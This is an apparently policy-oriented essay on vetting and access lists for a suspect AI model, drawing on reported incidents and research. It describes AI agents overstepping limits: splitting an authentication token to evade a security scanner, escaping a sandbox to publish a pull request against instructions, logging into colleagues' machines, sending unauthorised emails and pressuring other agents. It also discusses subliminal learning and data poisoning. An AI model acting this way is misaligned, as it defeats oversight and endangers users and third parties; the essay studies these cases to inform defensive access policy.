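An agent that can act through its user's accounts does not need to mislead the user. OpenAI gave its long-running model a problem that other systems had solved in private submissions, and the model tried to retrieve their answers from the system that scored the work. A security scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model split the token in two, disguised the halves and rejoined them only when the program ran, so the scanner never encountered the whole token.

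The model had written in its comments to the user that it was evading the scanner. An attentive user could have stopped it, which is a point in favour of vetting, since a developer can require vetted users to pay attention. But OpenAI also warns that each step in a long job can look acceptable when the sequence as a whole is not, and few people will read every comment an agent makes over several days.

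OpenAI later replayed some of the model's earlier tasks with new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be low in severity. In one of these, the model noticed that a computing resource had disappeared and began logging into the same employee's other machines. It then tried and failed to get into colleagues' machines. In another, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out. In both cases, the possible damage depended on permissions, not on the employee's honesty.

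NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic's admission that its model Opus 4.6 had, in rare instances, sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks. Anthropic staff also saw the model aggressively acquiring authentication tokens during internal pilot use.

Some of the clearest examples involve users that any vetting process would have approved. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment at an outside evaluator and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Separately, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

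As in OpenAI's test, the models were intentionally running without their cyber safeguards, which illustrates a danger of vetting. A developer concerned mainly about misuse has good reason to relax safeguards for users it trusts. But if the model itself is suspect, relaxing them gives the model more freedom, and the users' trustworthiness doesn't offset that.

Vetting can still reduce this risk indirectly. A developer that knows its customers can ask them to run the agent from an account with narrow permissions, and can contact them quickly if something goes wrong. An identity check without these measures does not provide this protection.

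### Outputs that travel beyond the user

Text, code and data can reach people who have never used the model that produced them. This happened in the spring of 2026 with OpenAI's long-running model, which nobody outside the company could use. OpenAI had set it to work on the NanoGPT speedrun contest and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The contest's instructions were to open a pull request on GitHub, which is a public proposal to change shared code, and the model followed those instead. Its sealed environment blocked access to the outside. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness, got out and published its result as pull request 287.

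The result was a new schedule for reducing the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step, and it led to a significant improvement. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but several contestants had already seen it. Six later records, ranging from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, cite it. One of these came from Prime Intellect's Claude Opus 4.7 agent, which read the pull request and built the discoveries into its own entry.

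Nobody had to decide to give the restricted model's work to a rival company's model. According to Prime Intellect, both of its agents could read the contest's current pull requests, and Claude devoted more of its information-gathering to them than Codex did.

This case did no obvious harm. Anyone could test the new schedule, and records had to pass a statistical check. But code with a hidden flaw could spread the same way, and a speed test would not reveal the flaw. Restricting access did not help here, even though the user group was smaller than any list of vetted customers, because the model published the result itself.

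People can also easily lose track of where an output came from. Claude's entry credited pull request 287, but the thank-you notes the two agents wrote for Prime Intellect's blog post name more than a dozen contributors and omit the pull request. OpenAI published an explanation of where the pull request came from on 20 July, more than two months after that post.

A model's faults can also spread more subtly through training data, because developers often train new models on the output of older ones. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, they instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers, then trained a "student" model on the rest. The student became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

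Later work extended the finding beyond numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that preferences can pass through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, even when the text contradicts the preference, and that content checks do not detect this. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that models trained on synthetic records of agents using tools misbehaved more often as agents, although broad tests for misalignment showed no increase. It also cites studies in which traits passed between different families of models, whereas the original effect needed teacher and student to share a base model.

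There are good reasons not to exaggerate this danger. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the number-list effect depends on a form of training called LoRA, which saves computing resources by adding a small set of adjustable weights and leaving the original ones alone. The effect disappeared when they retrained the whole model. It also depended heavily on the system prompt. In one test, a student model trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves named wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training. Removing the system prompt used in training reduced this to 12.9%.

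The effect can also repair misaligned models. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that the direction of the change depends mainly on the teacher, and that training with an aligned teacher returned misaligned students close to their original level. Anthropic considered a model that deliberately poisons its successor's training data, and judged that such a model would need far more data than one session could produce. Subtly poisoned data would also have to compete with ordinary training on clean data.

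Vetting should help against poisoned training data, because poisoning takes many repeated acts and a developer can forbid a few known customers from training models on the output. It is less useful against a single flawed piece of code. Once a customer has published that code, it can be copied by people who were never vetted and have agreed to no conditions.

### Users who campaign to keep the model

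Honest users may also resist a developer's attempt to withdraw a model they like. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had become emotionally attached to GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests. GPT-4o need not have aimed for this, since a model can gain defenders simply by being agreeable.

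A misaligned model might go further and encourage its users to act. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether persuasion could change behaviour as well as opinions. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to professional fundraisers, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7. Giving away part of a small bonus is a much smaller step than lobbying a company, and about four and a half months later there was no detectable effect on a new donation. But the result suggests that a model could prompt small acts of support among people who talk to it regularly.

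METR found that some agents in the Hugging Face incident recruited other agents. They looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them, sometimes with considerable pressure, to run experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own tasks for the benefit of the group. The recruits were agents rather than people, and they may have been easier to convince because OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in certain cases.

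Vetting replaces a large number of users who are emotionally attached to the model with a few organisations that are probably less so. A developer can also tell these organisations in advance that access may end. But they may have more influence than individual users. A company that depends on the model for essential work can threaten to leave or complain directly to the developer's management, and its complaint may be entirely reasonable. The developer will probably also ask these customers how the model has behaved, and it should consider that their interest in keeping access could bias their answers.

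### Fewer users, but half the privileges

Counting users can be misleading, as an example with assumed numbers shows. Suppose 10 million members of the public use a model and 0.1% of them, or 10,000 people, can change software that other people rely on. The developer then restricts the model to 5,000 engineers, 50 at each of 100 organisations, all of whom can make such changes. The number of users falls 2,000-fold, but the number who can change such software only halves.

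Suppose that each month the model attempts a harmful change through one in every 10,000 of these privileged users. Suppose also that ordinary review catches 20% of the attempts, while the vetted organisations agree to stricter review that catches 80%.

| | Open to the public | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 10,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Users who can change software others rely on | 10,000 | 5,000 |
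| Their share of all users | 0.1% | 100% |
| Attempted harmful changes a month | 1 | 0.5 |
| Attempts that review misses | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The number of attempts that get through falls eightfold. Restricting access halves the number, and stricter review cuts it by a further factor of four. If the vetted organisations kept their old review process, 0.4 attempts a month would still get through.

The halving is also easily undone. If the remaining engineers use the model twice as heavily as before, the number of attempts returns to one a month. If their software reaches four times as many people as the average privileged user's, the expected harm doubles unless review improves. Both are plausible, because a developer is likely to keep the customers who depend on the model most. But if 1% of public users had high privileges instead of 0.1%, the same restriction would cut the number of privileged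 users 20-fold. Which customers keep access matters more than how many do, so a developer needs to estimate its customers' privileges before it can predict what a restriction will achieve.

### Whether vetting reduces the risk or concentrates it

Anthropic's reasoning about its own model supports the worry about concentration. Six of the eight pathways in its February 2026 report concern the use of Opus 4.6 inside Anthropic. The company expected a substantial share of the catastrophic risk to come from this internal use, because its own staff are likely to give models many of the most powerful permissions first. Anthropic has far fewer staff than customers, so the permissions staff give the model matter more here than the number of people using it. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to certain customers, also focuses on what a model could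 do with powerful permissions inside an organisation.

In the other two pathways, the model acts through outside customers, either by sabotaging research at another well-resourced AI developer or by distorting decisions within a major government. Anthropic judged monitoring to be a weak protection in the government case and relied mainly on its finding that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have the persistent aims such sabotage would require. A developer with a suspect model can't rely on that finding, because it doubts the model's aims. A government department could also have a strong claim to continued access.

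Anthropic also monitored outside use much less than internal use. Automatic checks covered at least 10% of prompts by most staff using its coding agent. The company had no monitoring aimed at sabotage for outside users, and relied on customers and researchers to report problems voluntarily. This was a reasonable choice for a model it considered low-risk. If a developer restricted access to a suspect model but changed nothing else, the most privileged customers would keep their access, and the developer would still rely on them to notice a fault.

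Vetting makes much better supervision possible because it leaves fewer users. A developer can ask 100 organisations to have a second engineer approve every change, which it couldn't ask of 10 million people. It can also warn each organisation about the suspected fault, tell it whom to call, and record where code written by the model has gone so that customers can find and remove it later. Anthropic argues that a handful of clearly detected sabotage attempts could be enough to make it remove or heavily modify a model. If so, vetted users don't have to catch every attempt, as long as they catch and report some early.

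OpenAI's experience with its long-running model gives this argument some support. OpenAI says limited, monitored use revealed faults that its tests had missed, and it built new tests from them. Several weeks after restoring access, it had seen no further serious attempts to get around the safeguards. But the users were OpenAI's own employees, and a company can usually see far more on its own systems than on a customer's. Even in this internal use, one result reached the public before OpenAI could withdraw it.

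On balance, vetting is worth doing if the developer uses the smaller number of customers to impose narrower permissions and closer checks.

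## Choosing who keeps access

The nearest working examples of an allowlist are two programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic set up in 2026 to control access to models with strong hacking skills. Both companies wanted to keep those skills away from criminals, so they ask mainly who applicants are and what they intend to do. Good answers still help when the model itself is suspect, but they don't show whether an applicant needs this model, could catch its errors or could stop it from acting.

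### How current programmes choose members

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which could come from a programmer fixing the code or from someone planning to attack it. Safeguards that judge only the request will block some honest work, so OpenAI checks users and relaxes the safeguards for those who pass.

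By April OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). In May it offered a more permissive model first to defenders of critical infrastructure, as *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes.

The programme now has two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for specialised cyber models. OpenAI weighs each applicant's identity, intended use and "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", as well as the risks. Individuals cannot apply for Red, a purchase does not guarantee access, and members may not extend their access to their own customers.

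Anthropic itself chose the first users of Claude Mythos Preview. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that the company would not release the model generally, because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

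In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. A successful attack on any of these organisations' code could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had also received access.

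Since October, organisations have been able to apply under published rules. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, and Glasswing members move to the highest:

- Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Individuals can apply.
- Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on an organisation's systems to find weaknesses. An organisation may have up to 75 approved users.
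- Specialized Access covers the same kind of testing on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. The cap is 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Operating critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify.

### Which criteria carry over

Some of these rules restrict the model as well as the user. For its upper two tiers, Anthropic requires outbound network controls, which limit what an agent can reach. It also requires members who use API keys to replace them at least every seven days, so a key copied by a thief or by the model soon stops working. Caps on the number of users keep the group small enough to warn and question. The ban on unapproved use in customer products slows the spread of the model's output.

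An in-house red team can support its application with professional certificates, published research or a redacted test report. Anthropic asks for these to establish that the team is genuine. They also give some idea of whether its members could recognise bad work, but not of whether they have time to look for it.

Identity documents, background checks, business registration and promises about purpose mainly protect against misuse. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) explains the reasoning behind such checks and proposes software that sorts a model's answers into risk categories and releases each one only to users with matching credentials. A virologist at a recognised laboratory could get an answer about viral surface proteins that a stranger could not. This approach is sensible for dangerous knowledge, but it does not test the model itself.

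Other features of these programmes would increase the risk from a suspect model. Members usually get weaker safeguards. In OpenAI's measurements, GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model for Daybreak Red, completed 95.0% of advanced hacking requests, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Glasswing favours organisations whose software affects the most people, which makes sense when the danger is an outside attacker. If the model is suspect, a flaw it leaves in that software could affect the same 100 million people.

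GPT-5.6-Cyber is a useful test of how such a programme handles misalignment. OpenAI built it on Sol and released it on 10 August, less than three weeks after disclosing Sol's part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said GPT-5.6-Cyber had not been involved, but acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks "whether from misuse or misalignment". It advised members to keep the model away from sensitive production systems and the open internet, monitor its actions and specify which systems it may touch.

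That is good advice for any suspect model, but OpenAI presented these steps as best practice and only encouraged Codex users to switch to auto-review. It did require hardware security keys for individual accounts, which stop a stranger from taking over a member's account. The measures that would restrain a misaligned model were largely voluntary. A developer restricting a suspect model should make them conditions of access.

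### Six tests for a suspect model

A user with good character and a legitimate purpose should also pass six tests. The developer should apply them to each use of the model, because an organisation may pass for one job and fail for another.

- Does the user need this model in particular? The applicant should have tried an older model, a competitor's or ordinary software, and be able to explain why it won't do.
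- Can the user check the work? This takes skill, time and access to the original records.
- Can the user give the model few privileges? Reading a copy of some code is safer than changing the original.
- Can the user contain the model's actions if it tries to exceed those privileges?
- Are the user's own accounts secure? If not, the list no longer determines who uses the model.
- Will the user report anomalies promptly, including ones that did no damage?

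Need should be the first test. If a user can manage without the model, letting them keep access adds risk for little benefit, however careful they are. A user who needs the model but fails another test may still be able to keep a narrower use.

Even very capable organisations can receive more output from a model than they can check. By June, Glasswing's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws with Mythos Preview, and Anthropic reported that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching them. A developer should therefore ask how many hours of review an applicant can supply. It is also safer to use a suspect model to look for problems than to certify that there are none, because an engineer can confirm a reported flaw by reproducing it but can't easily confirm that code the model passed as clean has no flaws.

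Containment should back up narrow privileges, not replace them, because most customers will not contain a model better than a leading AI company did. OpenAI found that its models had escaped their test environment through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, the program that supplied them with software packages.

OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, the Japanese version of the programme's application form, requires customers to tell the company immediately if they suspect unauthorised access to their credentials or misuse of them. A contract for a suspect model should extend this duty to unexpected behaviour by the model itself. Under the same terms, OpenAI can suspend a customer at its sole discretion and without a refund, which could discourage customers from reporting problems. A developer can promise not to penalise honest reports, but a report may still lead it to withdraw the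 model from everyone.

### Applying the tests to each group

The developer's own staff are easy to overlook because they have access by default. Some must keep it, since nobody else can retrain the model, but staff also give models very powerful permissions. The engineers investigating the fault need the suspect model, while colleagues who merely like it for everyday coding can use another. No staff should use the suspect model to help train its successor or to work on the systems that monitor it.

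Outside safety researchers have the clearest need for access, because they are studying the model itself and cannot substitute another. They also need few privileges on anyone else's systems. Developers already treat them as a distinct group. Anthropic named safety testers among its priorities for later Glasswing expansions, and SecurityBrief UK reported that OpenAI gave an earlier cyber model to the US and British government AI institutes to evaluate. They are weaker on containment, because a good experiment may deliberately give the model room to misbehave, as the British institute's internet test of Claude Mythos 5 did.

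The tests conflict most sharply for services whose failure would endanger people. Suppose a power company uses the model to forecast demand, review its control software's code and reroute electricity when a line fails. Losing all three uses at once could cause a blackout, so the company has a great need to keep access, but the privileges that let the model reroute electricity would also let it cause a blackout.

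The company's need for the model should not outweigh the risk from its privileges, so the developer should consider each use separately. The company can keep the forecasts if it compares them with those of its older system. It can keep the code review if the model works on an isolated copy and engineers reproduce each flaw. Staff or older software should take over rerouting again. If the changeover takes a week, the model could recommend actions in the meantime and a qualified person could carry them out, provided that person has time to judge them. An operator with thirty seconds to act will probably follow every recommendation, which would leave the model controlling the grid in practice.

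A small hospital has fewer specialists than a large one, so it may need the model more, but it is also less able to check the answers.

The line between safer and riskier uses is clearer for cyber defenders. An investigator can give the model copied logs of an attack, with no access to live systems, and check its account against the records. Letting an agent change firewalls or revoke passwords during an attack is riskier because it requires broad privileges and leaves little time for checking. A suspect model also should not investigate an incident that it or a sibling model may have caused unless there is no practical alternative, as was the case when METR relied on Sol.

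Large business customers often meet every criterion except need. A bank may have excellent engineers and tight security, but it should move its work to another model if it can. The developer will be tempted to make an exception because such customers pay the most. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) warns that a company may favour an arrangement that attracts more paying customers even if it also helps malicious users. OpenAI's rule that a purchase doesn't guarantee access is worth copying. If a customer can't switch at once, the developer could give it a fixed period to do so and allow no new uses in the meantime.

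Government bodies range from national cyber agencies to small local councils, so official status says little about whether a body can handle a suspect model. Under an agreement that began in October 2026, OpenAI is to approve every verified US government body for Daybreak Blue, including state, local and tribal ones. That policy is reasonable for a model the developer trusts, but Anthropic's approach is better for a suspect model because it requires government red teams to provide much the same evidence of skill as company red teams.

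A specialised agency might keep the model for evaluation or for defending its networks. The model is poorly suited to drafting policy or deciding individual cases, because slanted advice is hard to detect and its consequences may be hard to undo. Governments can also influence who gets access, as when the US government approved customers for an OpenAI release in June 2026. A developer with written criteria for access will find it easier to refuse a department whose goodwill it needs.

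### Hugging Face's exclusion

In July 2026, Hugging Face urgently needed a capable model to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents they were. According to the disclosure, the company had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse and first tried leading commercial models. Its requests contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked them.

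Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen credentials left Hugging Face's systems. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later technical account, according to which open-weight models, GLM-5.2 in particular, deciphered most of the attackers' encrypted instructions.

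The first disclosure does not name the commercial models, but Fortune (2026) reported that a later one identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work". OpenAI announced on 21 July that it had admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber. By then Hugging Face had stopped the attack and begun reconstructing it without OpenAI's help.

Misuse safeguards caused this exclusion, and Hugging Face had not been removed from any list. But a defender that loses a suspect model could be in the same position, so the case is a good way to try out the six tests. Hugging Face urgently needed a capable model, but it did not need a particular one, since GLM-5.2 worked. Sol would have been an especially poor choice because other copies of Sol had taken part in the break-in it would have been analysing, though nobody at Hugging Face could have known that at the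 time. An automatic exemption for any defender under attack would therefore be unwise, and the developer may do better to help the defender get a different model.

That help has to be ready in advance. Anthropic aims to decide applications for Defense Access within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks, though Red Team Access decisions currently take longer. The attackers' actions that Hugging Face reconstructed spanned about four and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that defenders should have a capable model tested and ready on their own hardware before an incident, but added that this was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, likewise advises having a tested model as the fallback rather than relying on an exception process.

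### Favouritism, advantage and smaller defenders

Any list of approved users can also raise the suspicion that the developer favoured organisations it has ties to. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among Glasswing's launch partners, and all three offer Anthropic's models through their cloud services. They maintain much critical software, so the choice is easy to defend on Anthropic's stated criterion, but outsiders can't tell whether business ties also counted.

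OpenAI's approach is to use clear criteria and automate the decisions over time. The company wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The aim is reasonable, but software can verify a passport much more easily than it can judge whether a team could contain an agent. A developer that relied on automatic checks would verify identity strictly but be lax about what matters most with a suspect model.

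Applicants also need a way to appeal automatic decisions. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher who belonged to Anthropic's programme said that OpenAI's programme had rejected them, apparently because of a fault. Support staff replied that they had no way to escalate the case. This is one person's account, but a hospital wrongly denied access would have more at stake.

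Members of a restricted list may also gain a commercial advantage. Axios raised the possibility that they would do research and build products that excluded organisations couldn't match, while the AI companies profited from selling access. A developer can reduce this advantage by letting members continue their existing essential work but not start anything new. Some advantage would remain, because members would still have access to a model that their excluded competitors had lost.

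The objection about smaller defenders is the hardest to answer. Willison (2026) argues in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that restrictions meant to improve safety may reduce it, because they hold defenders back while open-weight models appear to have no such limits. The argument is weaker for a suspect model, which could itself harm the defender. But a small organisation may have no substitute ready, and the six tests make its position worse because, although an identity check costs little, isolated machines and a second reviewer are expensive.

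Anthropic has tried to serve smaller defenders without giving them direct access. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run the model in the background and return only a specific result, such as a security alert or a suggested patch. In Anthropic's own product, a person must approve each patch. The company also set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. Returning only a specific result stops a malicious customer from steering the model towards an attack. It protects much less against a misaligned model, because the patch could be harmful and the customer sees little of how the model produced it.

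The managed services that Anthropic permits under its verification programme suit a suspect model better. A security firm's staff use the model on a customer's behalf, and the customer receives only work that the staff have reviewed. A small hospital could rely on experts it couldn't afford to employ. But one firm may serve many hospitals, so a flaw its reviewers miss could reach all of them. The developer would need to know how many clients each firm serves and how much review each job receives.

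### Publishing the rules in advance

Kembery and Reed propose that leading AI companies publish "Responsible Access Policies". Each policy would explain how the company tests what a model can do under different kinds of access, how it assesses different groups of users, and when it will grant or revoke access. They suggest a grid with a row for each group, such as governments, trusted auditors, researchers and the public, and a column for each kind of access, from a chat window to downloading the weights. Each cell would record whether the evidence suggests the combination is safe and beneficial, undesirable or still uncertain.

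A published policy helps limit favouritism because the developer commits itself before it knows which customers will want an exception. It also lets customers prepare, either by testing a substitute if they would lose the model or by building the isolated environment they would need to keep it. Kembery and Reed add that outsiders could audit and contest the rules. They also warn that a policy a company doesn't put into practice could weaken the demand for legislation without making access safer.

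They made their proposal in 2024, when they criticised OpenAI's safety framework for mentioning trusted parties without defining them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published much more about how users can join. Anthropic lists the evidence it accepts, its target response times and a right to reapply after seven days. But its rules for removing members cover users who violate its policies. A developer also needs rules for removing users who have done nothing wrong when the problem is with the model.

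For that purpose, the grid should cover what the model can do on the user's systems as well as what the user can do with the model. Two customers with identical API access can present very different risks if one only asks questions and the other lets an agent change its accounts. A first version could be as short as this:

| Group | Conditions for keeping access | Permitted uses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Assigned to the investigation; no access from the model to monitoring systems | Diagnosing, retraining and testing the model |
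| Outside safety researchers | Isolated environment; secure accounts; prompt reports of anomalies | Studying the model, not using its work |
| Services whose failure would endanger people | No substitute yet; qualified staff with time to check; a plan to switch | Forecasts and advice; no direct control |
| Cyber defenders | Skilled reviewers; copied data; no sign that the model or a sibling caused the incident | Analysing logs and finding flaws; no changes to live systems |
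| Large business customers | Proof that switching needs time; a fixed end date | Existing essential work, with human review |
| Governments | The same tests as other users, applied to each agency | Evaluation and network defence; no decisions about policy or individuals |

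## Checking identities and keeping the access list secure

A developer has to verify the identities of its vetted users and stop anyone else from using their access. The second task is ongoing, because a user who passes every check may change jobs, share the account or leak its password within months.

### The checks in order

The procedure starts by checking the applicant's identity. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals who apply to OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders must show government ID and pass know-your-customer (KYC) checks, and that OpenAI also considers signals such as device health. These checks stop applicants who invent an identity or refuse to give their real name, but they also reject some honest applicants. In a forum post, *Organization Verification Blocked after Identity Mismatch*, a company describes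 starting OpenAI's verification from one employee's account and scanning the ID of another, its official representative. The faces did not match, and nobody at the company could then restart the process.

Determined applicants can still get past identity checks. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, found that each check American AI companies added, from phone numbers to live selfies, created a market for ways around it. Some suppliers recruit real people to pass the check for somebody else, so even a check that confirms a real person doesn't show that the same person will use the account.

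The developer then finds out who controls the applicant. Since September 2025, Qian reports, Anthropic has refused any entity that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in regions it does not serve, such as China. The rule covers subsidiaries registered elsewhere. Tracing owners through company registers takes staff time, and a fixed threshold misses control through a contract or a minority stake. With a suspect model, the developer also needs to know who can order the customer to stop using the model.

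Recording a customer's stated use takes little effort, but it helps staff detect few problems at first because anyone can describe a respectable purpose. It becomes more useful later, when staff can compare the stated use with what the customer does. OpenAI treats false information on its application form as a material breach of contract and requires customers to report changes. For a suspect model, the form should also list the systems the model will access and the permissions it will have there.

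After approval, the developer ties access to particular people, devices and keys. OpenAI approves specific user accounts and API keys within each organisation, and individual members must sign in with a physical security key. Because people lose keys, a hospital would need spares. OpenAI imposes a 48-hour wait on members who have to recover their accounts, and those who lose every sign-in method and recovery key may be locked out permanently.

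A physical key protects a person's login but not an API key, which is a string of characters that any software can present. OpenAI therefore also only accepts requests to its GPT-6 Cyber model from internet addresses it has approved in advance. This makes a copied API key much less useful, unless the thief can send requests through the customer's own machine.

The next check covers resellers and customers' own users. O'Brien and colleagues note that people who use a model through someone else's application are harder to identify than paying customers, and that doing so may require KYC checks and data-sharing rules. OpenAI bans sharing or reselling access without written consent, and its terms for government access also prohibit passing on other people's requests. These rules cover a legitimate member that starts reselling access. They also prevent some useful services, and a security firm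 that is allowed to serve clients may have to disclose who those clients are.

Periodic rechecks catch changes in staff, ownership and security settings, but each one can introduce mistakes. OpenAI found a technical fault in its own verification process, removed the affected individual accounts and told their owners to apply again, with no guarantee of success. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a user who had been approved for more than a month describes losing access this way and then being judged ineligible, with support staff unable to restore the earlier approval. This is only one user's report, but it is a good reason to let essential users keep narrow access during a recheck, unless there are signs that someone has taken over their account.

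The developer must be able to revoke access quickly. OpenAI warns that changes to a project's API access can take about 15 minutes to take effect, which is a long time when an agent is doing damage. Revoking access should also end sessions already running. When revocation is fast, a mistaken one can interrupt essential work before anyone notices, so the developer also needs a phone number for each customer.

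### A stolen key at METR

A well-designed system can still fail because of one misplaced credential. METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, receives early access to unreleased models and is the kind of user a developer would want on its list. In February 2026, METR (2026) said that its staff could log in only with physical keys or similar credentials, that most services accepted only preapproved devices, and that researchers could see transcripts only from models they had permission to study.

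The following month attackers stole one of its API keys. METR (2026) explains that a researcher had been running agents on a personal rented server, which could be reached from the internet through a Google login. The researcher had relied on AI to write the software, and a flaw in it silently turned off the login, so anyone could get in for several days. An attacker found the server, probably by searching newly registered websites for signs of AI projects, and asked one of the agents for its key.

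The attacker also set up a way to return to the server. Over three weeks the attacker used the key to consume credits worth about $600,000, or nearly $29,000 a day. METR gives several reasons why nobody noticed:

- Its staff were used to huge experiments, and testing unreleased models had accustomed them to strange error messages about usage limits, many of them spurious.
- Its internal dashboard did not show all users which requests had hit those limits.
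- The model's developer had provided the credits free of charge, so there was no bill to alarm anyone and no natural ceiling on spending. At the time, METR could not set a spending limit on such a key.

When staff realised the usage was not part of any evaluation, they traced it to the server. They revoked all of the researcher's access, replaced every credential on the machine, copied the researcher's laptop for analysis before wiping it, and told the AI company. METR later tightened its rules on keeping credentials on personal equipment and added spending alerts where it could.

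The theft did less harm than it might have because the key worked only on public models. METR protects keys more strictly when they give access to unreleased models or models without their usual safeguards, and this researcher had none of those keys. A developer should insist on the same stricter protection for keys to a suspect model, even if the model was on public sale a week earlier.

In early May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers appeared to want money and may have been looking for access to the most capable AI models. They used AI agents heavily to search for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords, scanned new services as they appeared and attempted to trick staff into revealing logins. METR shut down nearly all its public services and cut off its staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out the scale of the attack.

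Around the same time, METR's public website for reading transcripts had a bug that could have exposed unpublished data, and someone had accidentally included some sensitive model output in that data. The attackers probed this part of the site in passing. METR took it down during the first response and restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher later found the bug and received a reward for reporting it.

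METR found no evidence that the attackers accessed sensitive data in either incident. An outside security firm, Calif, checked the findings on the stolen key and did its own assessment. METR argues that to get sensitive data through the website bug, the attackers would have had to discover the bug, pick out the sensitive transcripts and download them without causing an error message. That sounds unlikely, but METR has since expanded its logging of database queries, which suggests that its earlier records were less complete than it would have liked.

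Neither incident involved a false identity. METR was a real organisation with a legitimate purpose, and the researcher was a real employee. The theft was also hard to spot because METR had good reasons to use models heavily and in unusual ways, as would many safety researchers on a restricted list.

### False accounts and resold access

The largest known evasion of access rules involves people trying to copy American models or buy access to them cheaply. Distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, is a standard way for a company to make a smaller version of its own model, but American AI companies forbid competitors from distilling theirs.

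Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy Claude with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

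American security agencies later made a broader accusation in an advisory of 8 September. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that they named six Chinese companies and described millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

Many people who get around the rules are ordinary developers and students. They often use a relay, a server that pools several accounts and forwards customers' requests to the AI company. Qian found relays selling access to Claude for as little as 10% of the official price. Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (2026) reports that the security company Team Cymru found more than 80,000 relays. Seventeen in one group sent about 81 gigabytes directly to Anthropic and received 1.4 gigabytes back. Team Cymru could not read the requests, so it could not tell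 whether the relays were copying the model. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants spend their days selling access to American models.

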